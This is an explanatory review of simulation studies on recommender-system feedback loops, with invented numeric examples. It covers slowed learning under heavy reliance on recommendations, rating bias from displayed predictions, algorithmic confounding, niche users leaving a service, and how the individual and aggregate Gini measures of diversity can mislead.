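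In an invented example, a music service has ten songs, and all its users have the same tastes. They would give song A 3.5 stars, song B 4.5 stars and each of the other eight 2 stars. The system predicts a song's rating by averaging its past ratings. It starts with one rating for each song, all accurate except B's, because the first person to rate B clicked 2 stars by mistake.

The system recommends the song with the highest predicted rating, which is A. Each user accepts the recommendation with probability η (the adoption rate) and otherwise picks one of the ten songs at random. If η is 1, everyone always plays A, so no new ratings of B arrive to correct the mistake.

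If the mistaken rating had been too high, it would not have lasted. Suppose the first person to rate one of the mediocre songs had given it 5 stars. The system would have recommended it, users would have played it and given it 2 stars, and its average would soon have dropped below A's. Following recommendations corrects predictions that are too high but not those that are too low.

If η is below 1, some users will eventually come across B. Two accurate ratings are enough to raise its average to (2 + 4.5 + 4.5)/3, or about 3.7, which is higher than A's 3.5. Each choice has a (1 − η)/10 probability of being an independent choice of B, so if everyone submits a rating, the system starts to recommend B after an average of 20/(1 − η) choices.

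| η | Average number of choices before the system recommends B | Average relevance before | Average relevance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 3.39 | 4.29 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 3.49 | 4.48 |
| 1 | never | 3.50 | – |

Relevance here is the number of stars users would truly give the songs they play. A user who follows the recommendation gets a 3.5-star song, while one who picks at random gets 2.4 stars on average. Each user does better by following, but if everyone always follows, nobody finds song B, which is worth 4.5 stars. When 90% of choices follow the recommendation (η = 0.9), users at first lose about 0.1 stars on average compared with always following, then gain about 0.8 once the system has discovered B. Most of that gain goes to users who follow recommendations, although the loss fell on those who chose at random.

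The other settings in Zhang and colleagues' model matter for the same reason. If only one listener in ten submits a rating, every waiting time in the table becomes ten times as long. If songs leave the catalogue after 1,000 choices and η is 0.99, B will usually disappear before the system has an accurate estimate of its quality.

These errors could go unnoticed. When η is 1, the system predicts 3.5 stars for the song that everyone plays, and everyone gives it 3.5 stars, so its predictions appear perfect. Its prediction for B is 2.5 stars too low, but this error doesn't show up in the service's own data. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues likewise warn that a real recommender's accuracy on the items people consumed may differ from its accuracy on the whole catalogue. Zhang and colleagues could avoid this problem because they knew what their simulated users thought of songs they had never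 played.

The illustration exaggerates how completely a recommender can get stuck. Real users have different tastes and histories, and collaborative filters use some users' ratings to predict what others will like. If one user's history leads the system to recommend B, that user may rate it, and the rating can improve predictions for everyone else. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that learning slowed rather than stopped.

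They advise designers to use past recommendations and choices to work out which strategies users follow, and then to adjust the system for long-term performance. In the illustration, a listener who always accepts the recommendation will never rate B unless the system recommends it, so the service could occasionally recommend songs with few ratings to such listeners. Some of these recommendations would be worse than A, since eight of the ten songs are.

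### Better predictions do not always bring more diversity

Since reliance slows learning and also lowers diversity, it is tempting to assume that the lost diversity comes from the system's mistakes, and that correcting them would restore it. In the illustration, it would not. Before the system discovers B, a share η of plays goes to A and the rest is spread evenly over all ten songs, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.9η. Afterwards the same share goes to B, and the Gini is still 0.9η. With η at 0.9 it is 0.81 in both periods. Users like what they hear much more, but the service as a whole is just as concentrated. (Over the whole history the Gini would be somewhat lower, because the totals would combine a period dominated by A with one dominated by B.)

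The result changes if tastes differ. Suppose two equally large groups of users disagree about A and B. The first would give A 4.5 stars and B 3.5, and the second would give the reverse, but the system mistakenly recommends A to both. With η at 0.9, A gets 91% of all plays and the Gini is 0.81. Once the system learns what the second group likes and recommends B to them, A and B get 46% each, and the Gini falls to 0.72.

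The loss of diversity from a recommender's incomplete information depends on which information is missing. If the system lacks data showing that everyone would love a particular song, adding that data will replace one hit with another. If it lacks data on a minority's tastes, adding that data will probably spread consumption out. Heavy reliance can reduce diversity in either case because more people take what the system recommends.

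Zhang and colleagues say that the paradox appeared consistently across a variety of user populations and consumption strategies, with both personalised and non-personalised recommendations. This makes the result less likely to depend on one particular setting, though all these runs use the same framework. In the more recent simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, higher adoption often made popular items more dominant, but the effect on collective demand depended on the algorithm and the type of product. The fall in aggregate diversity therefore seems common but not inevitable.

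### Mixing personal recommendations with popularity

Zhang and colleagues found that the relevance of what simulated users consumed improved substantially over time when users relied partly on personal recommendations and partly on what was popular. They call this effect "quality-rises-to-the-top", and it did not occur when users followed popularity alone.

A plausible explanation is that personal recommendations help good items reach more users early on, and popularity then spreads them further. Suppose a song has only a few fans. Personal recommendations bring it to other people with similar histories, and some of them play it. Once enough people have played it, the song appears on the list of popular songs, where people with different histories can find it. If users followed only the popular list, the song would probably never get onto it, because hardly anyone would play it. If they followed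 only personal recommendations, it might stay within the group that first discovered it.

On this explanation, relevance improves because many people come to consume the same good items, which could easily lower aggregate diversity. In an extreme case, ten people who each play a different 3.5-star song all switch to the same 4.5-star song. Relevance rises by one star, but the Gini coefficient over the eleven songs rises from 0.09 to 0.91.

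There is also some evidence that the popularity-based half of the mixture concentrates consumption. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a list of the five best sellers concentrated sales more than the standard personalised filter did. Porcaro and colleagues describe another simulation, by Hazrati and colleagues, in which non-personalised recommendations led to the least diverse choices of all the methods compared. Zhang and colleagues present the mixed strategy as a way to improve relevance, and their result gives no reason to expect that adding a bestseller list to a personalised service will make its users' consumption more diverse.

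### When the prediction changes the rating

In the simulations so far, users' ratings reflect only their own taste, but experiments show that ratings change when a site displays its prediction. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review studies in which researchers raised or lowered the predicted rating that participants saw, then asked them to rate the item. On a five-star scale, changing the displayed prediction by one star moved the average rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television shows, songs and jokes.

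The effect also appeared when participants rated a programme they had only just watched, so it can't be due entirely to people forgetting how much they had liked something. It persisted when money was involved. In one set of experiments, participants had to listen to samples of songs and could then buy the songs at a price they named. Raising the displayed rating by one star increased what they were willing to pay by almost 20%.

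These biased ratings become training data. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2023) simulated the consequences in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, using the same general framework as the 2020 paper. In their simulations, the bias significantly reduced prediction accuracy, consumption relevance and consumption diversity over time, and these losses grew faster than the bias.

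The ten-song illustration shows how this can happen. Suppose the service displays its predicted rating beside every song, and each listener's rating shifts from their true opinion toward the displayed number by a fraction k of the gap. The first person to discover B then sees a prediction of 2 stars for a song they would otherwise rate 4.5. If k is 0.35, they give it 4.5 − 0.35 × 2.5, or about 3.6 stars. This raises B's average only to 2.8, so the next person who finds B sees 2.8 and also rates it too low, though by less.

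| k | Ratings needed before B overtakes A | Average number of choices this takes when η is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 2,800 |

Increasing k from 0 to 0.35 doubles the time needed to correct the mistake, but a further increase of the same size makes it seven times as long. The experiments do not establish that the bias is exactly proportional to the gap, and 0.7 is much larger than the measured effect. But the table suggests why the harm in the simulation by Zhou and colleagues might be out of proportion to the bias.

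The two feedback problems reinforce each other. Fewer people try B when they rely on recommendations, and the displayed prediction makes each of their ratings less informative. The displayed prediction also makes the system look more accurate than it is. The first listener to find B gives it 3.6 stars, so the service measures an error of 1.6 stars, although its prediction was wrong by 2.5.

Zhou and colleagues found that the bias affected less popular items and items with less distinctive content more. Unpopular items are probably more affected because they have few ratings, and one misleading rating out of two can change a prediction much more than one out of a thousand. This would also help explain the loss of diversity, since the system would be most likely to underrate the items that could have spread consumption more widely.

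In an earlier version of the study, released in 2022, Zhou and colleagues also tested deliberate changes to the system's predictions. Altering the predictions for a few items for a short time made the effects of the bias substantially worse, and these effects persisted in users' consumption long afterwards. A seller who inflated a product's predicted rating for a week might therefore benefit for much longer, because the ratings people gave that week would remain in the database.

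How much of this applies to a real service depends on what it shows its users. In experiments that Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues describe, lists of top recommendations caused no discernible bias in ratings if they appeared without numbers. When predicted ratings were visible, graphical displays reduced the bias, but none of the seven designs tested removed it completely. Average ratings from other users influenced people's ratings about as much as personal predictions did. A service that only shows a row of albums may therefore avoid biased ratings, but it can still have the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified, because the row affects which albums people try.

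Correcting the ratings afterwards is difficult. Zhou and colleagues found that a method using only past ratings was unlikely to work, and they proposed two approaches that use additional information a platform could collect. Without a record of the predictions people saw, a platform can't tell whether a rating of 3.6 stars came from someone who thought the song deserved 3.6 or from someone who thought it deserved 4.5 but had seen a prediction of 2.

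## What does retraining on influenced choices add, and do users lose by it?

A music service that doesn't ask for ratings can treat each play as evidence of a user's taste, but people play some songs only because the service put them at the top of the screen. If the service retrains its model on those plays without accounting for its own influence, the model will count plays caused by its recommendations as evidence of taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. A confounder is something that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Here the confounder is the user's taste, which affects both the current recommendation, through the user's past choices, and the user's current choice.

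An invented example shows what two rounds of retraining can do. A service has 100 listeners, of whom 60 prefer folk and 40 prefer jazz. Before the service adds a recommender, each listener plays one song from their preferred genre. The service then puts the genre with more plays in its records at the top of everyone's screen. In each round, a listener takes this recommendation with probability 0.5 and otherwise plays their preferred genre.

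The service puts folk at the top because it has more plays. In the first round, all 60 folk fans play folk, and so do about 20 of the jazz fans. The records now contain 140 folk plays out of 200, or 70%. The service retrains, keeps folk at the top, and gets another 80 folk plays in the second round. Folk's lead over jazz has grown from 20 plays to 80 and then to 140. Its share of the records has reached 73%, although 60% of listeners still prefer it.

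Individual listeners' histories also become less reliable guides to their tastes. After two rounds, about 10 of the 40 jazz fans have taken the recommendation both times, so their histories contain one jazz song and two folk songs. If the service now starts to personalise by recommending each listener's most-played genre, it will recommend folk to these listeners. It would have classified all 100 listeners correctly from their first plays alone, but with three times as much data it misclassifies about ten.

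An offline test might not reveal the problem. Suppose an analyst hides the plays from the second round and checks how well two models predict them. A model that predicts according to each person's true taste gets about 80 right (the folk fans, plus the jazz fans who ignored the recommendation). A model that predicts folk for everyone also gets 80. On choices made without recommendations, the first model would have scored 100 and the second 60. Chaney and colleagues warn that tests on confounded data favour algorithms similar to the one running during data collection. They mention the public MovieLens datasets, which come from a site that uses collaborative filtering. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model.

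Besides influence on choices, confounding can arise when engineers leave out information the system has, for instance by splitting a recommender into separate modules, as Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) show in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*.

### Training once and training at every step

To measure the effect of the loop, Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users and a catalogue that gains ten new items at every step. They averaged the results over ten randomly generated "worlds". Each user has a fixed utility between 0 and 1 for each item, which depends on how well the item's attributes match the user's preferences. Users know roughly 98% of this utility before they choose. Each user consumes one item per step and never repeats an item.

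Users choose the item with the highest value of

(known utility) × (position in the list)^−0.8

An item in second place therefore has to be worth about 1.7 times as much to the user as the top item for the user to choose it, and an item in tenth place more than six times as much. These users are almost perfectly informed, and the recommender influences them almost entirely through the order of the list. In Fleder and Hosanagar's terms, the recommender affects salience and has very little effect on awareness.

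The simulation compares six recommenders. One ranks items by popularity, one by how well their attributes fit the user (content filtering), one by matrix factorisation, and one by what the user's friends consumed (social filtering). A random recommender and an ideal one, which uses every user's true utility, serve as benchmarks. The ideal one matters because two people with the same taste should end up with many of the same items.

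Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders in two ways. In the first, users saw only new items in random order for 50 steps, then the system trained once and ran for another 50. In the second, the random period lasted 10 steps and the system retrained at each of the remaining 90. The paper gives the simulation's length as 1,000 intervals, which doesn't fit either schedule. Ten new items at each of 100 steps make 1,000 items, so the figure is probably the size of the final catalogue. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description in *T-RECS*, and interpreted that description as 100 steps and 1,000 items.

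To measure user similarity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender's model rated as most similar, calculated the Jaccard index of their histories, and subtracted the index the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more similar than ideal, but the excess soon disappeared. When they were retrained, all except the random recommender made users more similar than ideal, and the excess kept growing. Lucherini and colleagues found the same broad pattern with 400 runs per recommender.

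Chaney and colleagues published their results as graphs and didn't give average effects as numbers. In slides for a talk on the study, they plot individual users on scales that run from −0.25 to 0.50 for the change in the Jaccard index and from −0.6 to 0 for utility relative to ideal. An index of 0.5 means that two users who have each consumed 100 items have about 67 in common. The effect on some users may therefore be large, but the scales don't show the effect on a typical user.

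It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two schedules comes from confounding. The retrained systems started with less random data and ran for 90 steps instead of 50. Only they could recommend items that arrived after the first training. A cleaner test would retrain on the same schedule, but only on choices the recommender had not influenced.

### Too similar to whom?

The result also depends on how the users are paired. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Simulation as Experiment* that the team that rebuilt the simulation misread this detail and paired users by their true preferences instead. With this change, which affected one line of code out of hundreds, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users less similar than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender made them far more similar than the random one did.

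Suppose Ana and Ben have the same taste and Carl's is different, but the system wrongly treats Ana and Carl as alike and recommends the same songs to both. Because of this error, Ana's listening overlaps with Carl's far more than it would under ideal recommendations, and with Ben's far less. Whether the measured overlap is too high or too low therefore depends on whether users are paired as the system pairs them or by their actual tastes.

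Each way of matching users selects people whom one of the two recommenders treats alike, so it tends to make that recommender look more homogenizing. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and every recommender except the random one still made users more similar than ideal. Popularity had the largest effect, followed by matrix factorization and social filtering at about the same level, then content filtering. The random pairs seem to be the better evidence that the population as a whole became too similar, since the reversal that Winecoff and colleagues found concerns matched pairs.

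### The same similarity with different concentration

Chaney and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient of consumption. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally similar to one another, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose four users each consume two of four items. If the first two users both consume A and B, and the other two both consume C and D, everyone has the same history as their nearest neighbour, and the Gini is 0. If all four consume A and B, everyone still matches their nearest neighbour, but the Gini is 0.5. Average similarity across all pairs is 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Something like this may have happened in the simulation, because content filtering made randomly paired users less alike than matrix factorisation did. Content filtering groups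 users by the attributes of what they like, so different groups can converge on different items.

Chaney and colleagues point out that concentrated demand may in turn affect what gets made. To test a version of this idea, Lucherini and colleagues extended the simulation with creators who shift their work towards the attributes that attracted users in the previous step. Over time each creator produced a narrower range of items, most of all with the popularity and social recommenders. But creators also narrowed with the random recommender, so they can specialise in response to demand even when no algorithm steers it.

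### Do users lose?

In the study by Chaney and colleagues, users became more similar as the loop repeated, without a corresponding gain in utility. With every recommender, the users who fell furthest short of their ideal utility also tended to be the ones who had become most similar to their nearest neighbours. These results are more specific than the claim in the study's title that confounding decreases utility.

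Chaney and colleagues take this to mean that homogenization can hurt some users by leading them to worse choices, particularly users with minority tastes that the model represents badly. The ten misclassified jazz fans fit this description, since they hear music they like less and their histories come to resemble those of folk fans. But the service's wrong estimate of their taste causes both the loss and the overlap, so the overlap itself isn't what harms them. If the service showed them random songs instead, they would have less in common with folk fans but might not like the music any better.

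The losses are also relative to a recommender that knows everyone's true utility, which no platform can build, so they don't show that users would be better off without recommendations. The simulation isn't well suited to test this, because its users already know nearly everything about every item. A recommender can help them only by sparing them the effects of a badly ordered list. When Fleder and Hosanagar let people learn about unfamiliar products from recommendations, people bought products closer to their tastes.

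The definition of utility gives variety no value, because an item is worth the same to a user whatever else they have consumed. Chaney and colleagues expect that the losses would be larger if variety counted. An item's worth also doesn't depend on how many other people have consumed it, so the model leaves out the pleasure of discussing a film that one's friends have seen. If that pleasure counted, some homogenization would benefit users.

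A fall in diversity is not enough to show that users have lost, even in a simulation. Consumption can become concentrated because everyone discovers a song they like best and switches to it, or because the service pushes jazz fans towards folk. The jazz fans lose only in the second case. A modeller can tell these cases apart by checking each user's true utility, as long as they check minorities separately, because the average over all users could rise while theirs falls. A platform has only the log, where a jazz fan who accepted two folk songs looks the same as someone who likes folk.

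### What happens to a minority's profile

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, used real data to study minorities. They started from about a million MovieLens ratings of 3,706 films by 4,331 men and 1,709 women. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, produced a list for every user, and simulated the user's selection from it, with higher-ranked films more likely to be selected. They then added an estimate of the user's rating to the data and trained again. They did this for three algorithms: a nearest-neighbour collaborative filter, a factorisation model called BPR, and a list of the most popular films the user had not yet seen.

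With all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list fell. Mansoury and colleagues call this share aggregate diversity, but it measures the films users were shown rather than the films they watched. BPR started with relatively high coverage and changed the most.

They also give a short derivation of why popularity rises. Suppose the data contain D ratings and the average popularity of the rated films is P. If users add K selections whose average popularity is higher by θ, the new average is

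P + Kθ/(D + K)

With about a million ratings and one new film per user, each round closes about 0.6% of the gap between the data and the recommendations. After 20 rounds, the simulated selections would make up about 11% of the data. The change is slow but always in the same direction, as long as θ is positive. The derivation assumes, but does not prove, that θ is positive, so it is not evidence against an algorithm that recommends films less popular than those people already watch.

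Mansoury and colleagues described each user's profile as the share of their films in each of 18 genres. They measured changes in these profiles with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is 0 when the two sets of shares p and q are identical and grows as they differ. Profiles moved further from their starting point in every round, and women's moved significantly further than men's. Men's and women's profiles also became much more alike, mainly because women's moved towards the initial profile of the whole population. That initial profile was already close to men's because men had supplied three quarters of the ratings.

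Part of the gap between women and men may simply come from profile size. The women had rated about 144 films each on average and the men about 174, so each added film changes a woman's profile slightly more. This difference is fairly small, though, and would not explain why women's profiles moved toward men's.

The simulation can't show whether the women were worse off, because its users have no true preferences and accept films based on their place in the list. Mansoury and colleagues specify that the system's representation of taste shifts, not taste itself. A real woman who disliked the recommendations could ignore them, which would slow the drift. If she accepted some anyway, the system's record of what she liked would become less accurate, as with the jazz fans.

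### When the loop runs away and when it settles

Users' tastes may also change. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied a single user whose interest in an item changes each time the service shows it. In the simplest version, interest μ becomes (1 + k)μ + b after each showing, where k and b are constants, and the value of k determines whether the user's interest settles.

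If k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, an interest of 1 stays at 1, and the gap between any other starting value and 1 shrinks by 10% with each showing. If k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, an interest of 1 still stays at 1, but the gap for any other value grows by 10% with each showing. After 50 showings, a user who starts at 1.1 reaches about 12.7 and strongly likes the item, while one who starts at 0.9 falls to about −10.7 and strongly dislikes it. Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove that this also happens in much more general models with random changes, if the service keeps showing the item.

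They then simulated a service that shows a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user is more likely to click on items that interest them more, and clicking or not clicking on an item slightly changes their interest in it, by an amount that differs between items. With every recommender except a random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items.

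More accurate systems caused faster degeneration. A recommender given the user's exact current interests caused it faster than two learning algorithms that had to estimate responses from clicks and sometimes tried uncertain items. Degeneration was fastest when the recommender was given information about which items gained the most interest with each click. It was slowest with random recommendations, but interests still drifted. Adding a little noise to an accurate system's predictions sped up degeneration, because the system then found items in which interest grew more quickly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

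A growing catalogue can keep users' interests from becoming ever more extreme if it means the service shows each item only a limited number of times. In the simulations, random recommendations needed only a slowly growing catalogue, while Thompson sampling, one of the learning algorithms, needed new items at a constant rate. No tested growth rate was enough for the two recommenders with perfect knowledge, because they kept returning to the items that worked best.

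These results concern one person and do not determine aggregate diversity, since a thousand users could each become obsessed with a different five items. They also make it harder to say what users lose. The recommender that narrowed interests fastest also got the most clicks in the long run, so it did very well by the user's new preferences. Chaney and colleagues could measure losses because they assumed that utility never changes. Once the system changes what people like, measuring losses requires choosing whether to judge the outcome by their old tastes or their new ones.

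*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* analyses a similar runaway loop in matrix factorisation. It also describes a large experiment at Facebook in which countering the amplification with measures tailored to individual users increased engagement.

### When users can leave

In all these simulations, users keep using the service however poor its recommendations are. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets them leave. Its model has a majority group and a niche group, each of which likes only its own kind of item. The recommender predicts a user's group from their data and retrains on data from the users who visit. Users visit more often after a correct prediction and less often after a wrong one. The model assumes that the recommender adapts much faster than visiting habits do.

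Let p be the majority's share of users, and let a and b be the rates at which majority and niche users visit. Niche users visit more over time if

p·a·C < (1 − p)·b·N

Here N measures how much the niche group's data help the system recognise niche users, and C measures how much the majority's data cause it to misclassify niche users as majority users. If C is zero or negative, the two groups are easy to tell apart and the niche group stays, however small it is. If C is positive, niche users begin to leave once p exceeds a threshold.

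Suppose C is half of N and both groups visit equally often. The threshold is then two thirds, so a majority of 60% is below it. If the majority starts visiting twice as often as the niche group, the threshold falls to one half, and the same 60% exceeds it. (This treats C and N as fixed, but in the model they also change with the visit rates.) A service can therefore seem to serve both groups at first and lose its niche users later. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, the threshold started at 0.53 and both groups began visiting more. One group's visits increased more than the other's, which lowered the threshold to 0.49, and the other group eventually left. Shashidhar and colleagues also prove that the system can't drive both groups away, since the recommender always fits at least one of them better than chance.

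The researchers compared the model with about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Nearly half of the listeners who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Fitted to these data, the model predicted that niche users would leave. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation but doesn't establish it, because niche listeners might leave for other reasons, such as gaps in the catalogue or a rival service that specialises in their music.

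If niche users leave, aggregate diversity falls even if the remaining users keep the same habits. In the folk and jazz example, losing all 40 jazz fans would raise folk's share of plays from 80% to 100%. Average satisfaction among active listeners would rise because everyone left prefers folk.

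## Can each person's consumption broaden while the population's narrows?

In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the discounted filter led people to buy a wider variety of products while total sales became more concentrated. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox, but both changes can happen together because people can all broaden their consumption by adding the same popular item. Researchers disagree about whether recommenders usually have this effect, and one research group has given two different answers.

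In October 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues concluded from simulated Amazon purchases that the feedback loop makes individual consumption more diverse but aggregate consumption less diverse. Four months later, after adding music data and more algorithms, they argued that the gain in individual diversity came from how they had made the comparison. Aggregate diversity still fell, but individual diversity now appeared to fall too.

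### The 2025 answer

The 2025 study simulated markets with seven recommenders and compared them after two years at six adoption rates from 0 to 1. The average person's Gini coefficient was 11% to 35% lower at full adoption than at zero, which Barlacchi and colleagues interpreted as more varied buying. With most of the recommenders, the Gini coefficient of total purchases rose.

NeuMF, a neural network based on matrix factorisation, produced the 35% fall. With NeuMF, the aggregate Gini at full adoption was about the same as without recommendations, and users' purchases became up to a third less similar. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and the items they have bought, produced the 11% fall. It raised the aggregate Gini by 28% and user similarity by 110%.

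LightGCN probably did not broaden anyone's consumption. At full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular items. Each list had 20 places, so everyone chose from the same list for two years, and purchases of all other items stopped. The individual Gini could still fall, because repeatedly picking from a short list can spread a person's purchases quite evenly over the items they have bought.

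NeuMF increased sales of obscure items, but mainly to people who had bought them before. Only items of medium or high popularity gained both sales and new buyers. With both recommenders, the individual Gini hardly changed for the tenth of customers who bought least. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that the models had learned too little about these customers to give them useful recommendations.

### The 2026 study

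The second study simulates 1,021 Amazon customers, who choose among 1,448 items, and 366 Last.fm listeners, who choose among 9,254 artists. It compares eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, running each combination five times. Users again pick from lists of 20, and the system retrains every month for 24 months.

A user who ignores the recommendations chooses from a personal set of known items, with a probability proportional to exp(V/τ). For a given user and item,

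V = c + G log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + ξ

Here c is the user's average number of interactions, G is the user's own Gini coefficient, and s is everyone's total consumption of the item so far. The constant λ sets a bonus for rare items, and ξ is random noise that the program redraws at each step. The value of τ for each user depends on how quickly that user tried new items in the real data.

The table compares the results at the end of the two years as adoption increases.

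| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini | Changes slightly, falling with some recommenders | Falls sharply with every recommender |
| Aggregate Gini | Generally rises, from 0.71 to 0.95 with SpectralCF | Changes little, and is often highest at intermediate adoption |
| User similarity | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by at most about 15% |

The paradox is therefore hard to see in either dataset. On Amazon, total purchases became more concentrated but individual diversity changed little, although the 2025 study had found large individual changes, also using Amazon data. On Last.fm, individual diversity changed a lot but aggregate diversity did not.

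The three recommenders that more than doubled user similarity on Amazon were SpectralCF (which analyses the network of users and items), BPR and DCN-V2 (a neural network that also uses information about users and items). They also produced the steepest rises in the aggregate Gini and the smallest gains in individual diversity. This may be because they recommended so few of the items. In a test before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations covered 1.7% of the items (about 25), DCN-V2's covered 4.1% and BPR's covered 7.5%, while those of the other five recommenders each covered at least 39%. If a system recommends the same few dozen items to everyone, consumption will become concentrated as more people follow its recommendations, even without retraining.

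With SpectralCF, coffee purchases rose 36% when adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Purchases of every other item in the sample that Barlacchi and colleagues illustrate fell, with electrical outlets down 86%. ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to appear in the same people's histories, also concentrated purchases on the most popular items, but it increased purchases of obscure ones.

On Last.fm, ItemKNN lowered the individual Gini the most, had the lowest aggregate Gini at full adoption, and brought new listeners to obscure artists. SpectralCF also lowered the individual Gini, but almost no artist gained listeners. People instead divided their time more evenly among artists they already played, which Barlacchi and colleagues caution against calling exploration.

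### Products or categories?

The 1,448 Amazon "items" are almost certainly product categories. The original data contain 939,082 products in 1,871 categories. Barlacchi and colleagues describe removing only users who were not active enough, which could hardly have reduced the products to 1,448, or about 1.4 per customer. The 2025 paper reports 1,561 categories in its version of the data, and both papers give examples such as coffee, vitamins and electrical outlets.

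This changes what the results mean, because categories can become more concentrated while products become less so. Suppose a shop sells two coffees and two lamps. At first, one coffee and one lamp sell four units each, and the others sell none. Later, each coffee sells three units and each lamp sells one. The Gini coefficient across the two categories rises from 0 to 0.25, since coffee now outsells lamps, but across the four products it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Products can also become more concentrated while categories do not, if sales stay even between categories but a single product comes to dominate each one.

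The Amazon results therefore show that simulated customers came to buy the same kinds of things, but not whether small sellers lost out to large ones, since a rise in coffee sales could help hundreds of small roasters or one large brand. User similarity has the same limitation, because two people who buy different coffees count as having coffee in common. Repeat purchases are also easier to explain for a category than for a product, since someone who buys coffee every month may be trying a new kind each time.

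The Last.fm results are about artists, so they don't show changes in which songs people play. That matters less if the question is whether new musicians can find an audience.

### Does individual diversity fall over time?

When Barlacchi and colleagues followed each population from month to month, the individual Gini rose at every adoption rate on both datasets. Populations that relied more on recommendations started with a lower Gini, but it then rose in much the same way. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

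Their results seem to support a weaker conclusion, because the individual Gini also rose at an adoption rate of zero. Recommendations therefore can't be the only cause of the rise, and they may contribute little to it, since the curves have similar shapes.

Individual diversity can fall over time and still be higher with recommendations than without them. For example, if the individual Gini rises from 0.5 to 0.6 without recommendations and from 0.4 to 0.5 with them, individual diversity falls in both populations but stays higher in the one with recommendations. On Last.fm, the difference was still large after two years.

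### How longer histories affect the measures

The individual Gini covers only the items a user has already consumed, so it can also rise simply because that history grows throughout the simulation. The 2025 data contain an average of about 450 purchases per customer over five years. At that rate, a typical customer would have made about 45 purchases when the simulation began and about 230 when it ended.

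An invented shopper has tastes that never change. When choosing independently, the shopper makes 10% of purchases in each of five favourite categories and 0.5% in each of 100 others. The table shows the expected results, first if the shopper always chooses independently, and then if the last 185 purchases are instead spread equally across a fixed list of 20 categories that includes the five favourites.

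| Shopper's history | Categories bought | Gini over categories bought | Gini over all 105 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 45 purchases | 25 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 230 purchases, all independent | 73 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 230 purchases, the last 185 from the list | 37 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

(These are approximations that ignore chance differences between equally liked categories.)

The independent shopper's tastes stay the same and the number of categories they have tried almost triples, yet their Gini over categories bought rises from 0.30 to 0.43, which would look like a loss of diversity. The Gini rises because purchases of the favourites accumulate while most of the other categories have only one or two purchases each. It doesn't have to rise for everyone, since a person who never bought from the same category twice would always have a Gini of 0.

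The last two rows show that the measure can also mislead when the number of purchases is the same. Following the list halves the number of categories the shopper buys from but slightly lowers the Gini over categories bought, which would look like a gain in diversity. This resembles LightGCN's effect in the 2025 study. The Gini over all 105 categories correctly shows that the list made the shopper's consumption much narrower. But it falls as an independent shopper's history grows, so it isn't suitable for comparing histories of different lengths either. A better test of change over time would compare equal numbers of purchases from early and late in the simulation.

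User similarity also tends to rise as purchase histories get longer. If two of these shoppers choose independently, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.22 after 45 purchases each and 0.55 after 230, because both gradually try most of the categories they like. In the 2026 study, similarity rose markedly over time on Amazon at every adoption rate, and longer histories probably explain part of this rise. They don't explain why similarity was higher in populations with higher adoption, since people in all of them made the same number of purchases.

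The rise in the aggregate Gini is harder to attribute to measurement. The formula includes every item in the catalogue, so longer histories would tend to lower the Gini by adding purchases of items that nobody had bought yet. Barlacchi and colleagues also found that the rise slowed down, which they interpret as the system approaching saturation, but a total that accumulates over time would slow down anyway.

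For example, suppose consumption has a Gini of 0.7 during six months of initial data, then jumps to 0.9 in the first simulated month and stays there, with the items in the same order of popularity. The Gini of the accumulated history is 0.80 after six simulated months, 0.83 after 12 and 0.86 after 24. The curve rises gradually and flattens, although monthly behaviour changed only once, at the start of the simulation. Because the accumulated history averages over all months, the curve could also flatten while monthly behaviour was still becoming more concentrated.

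### What independent users choose

The formula for independent choices may also explain why the individual Gini rises at zero adoption. The term c is the same for all of a user's options, so it doesn't affect which one the user chooses. The choice depends only on the item's popularity, temporary noise, and a bonus that is negligible unless the item is rare. Personal taste therefore enters only through the set of known items, 40% of which are the user's own most frequent past choices.

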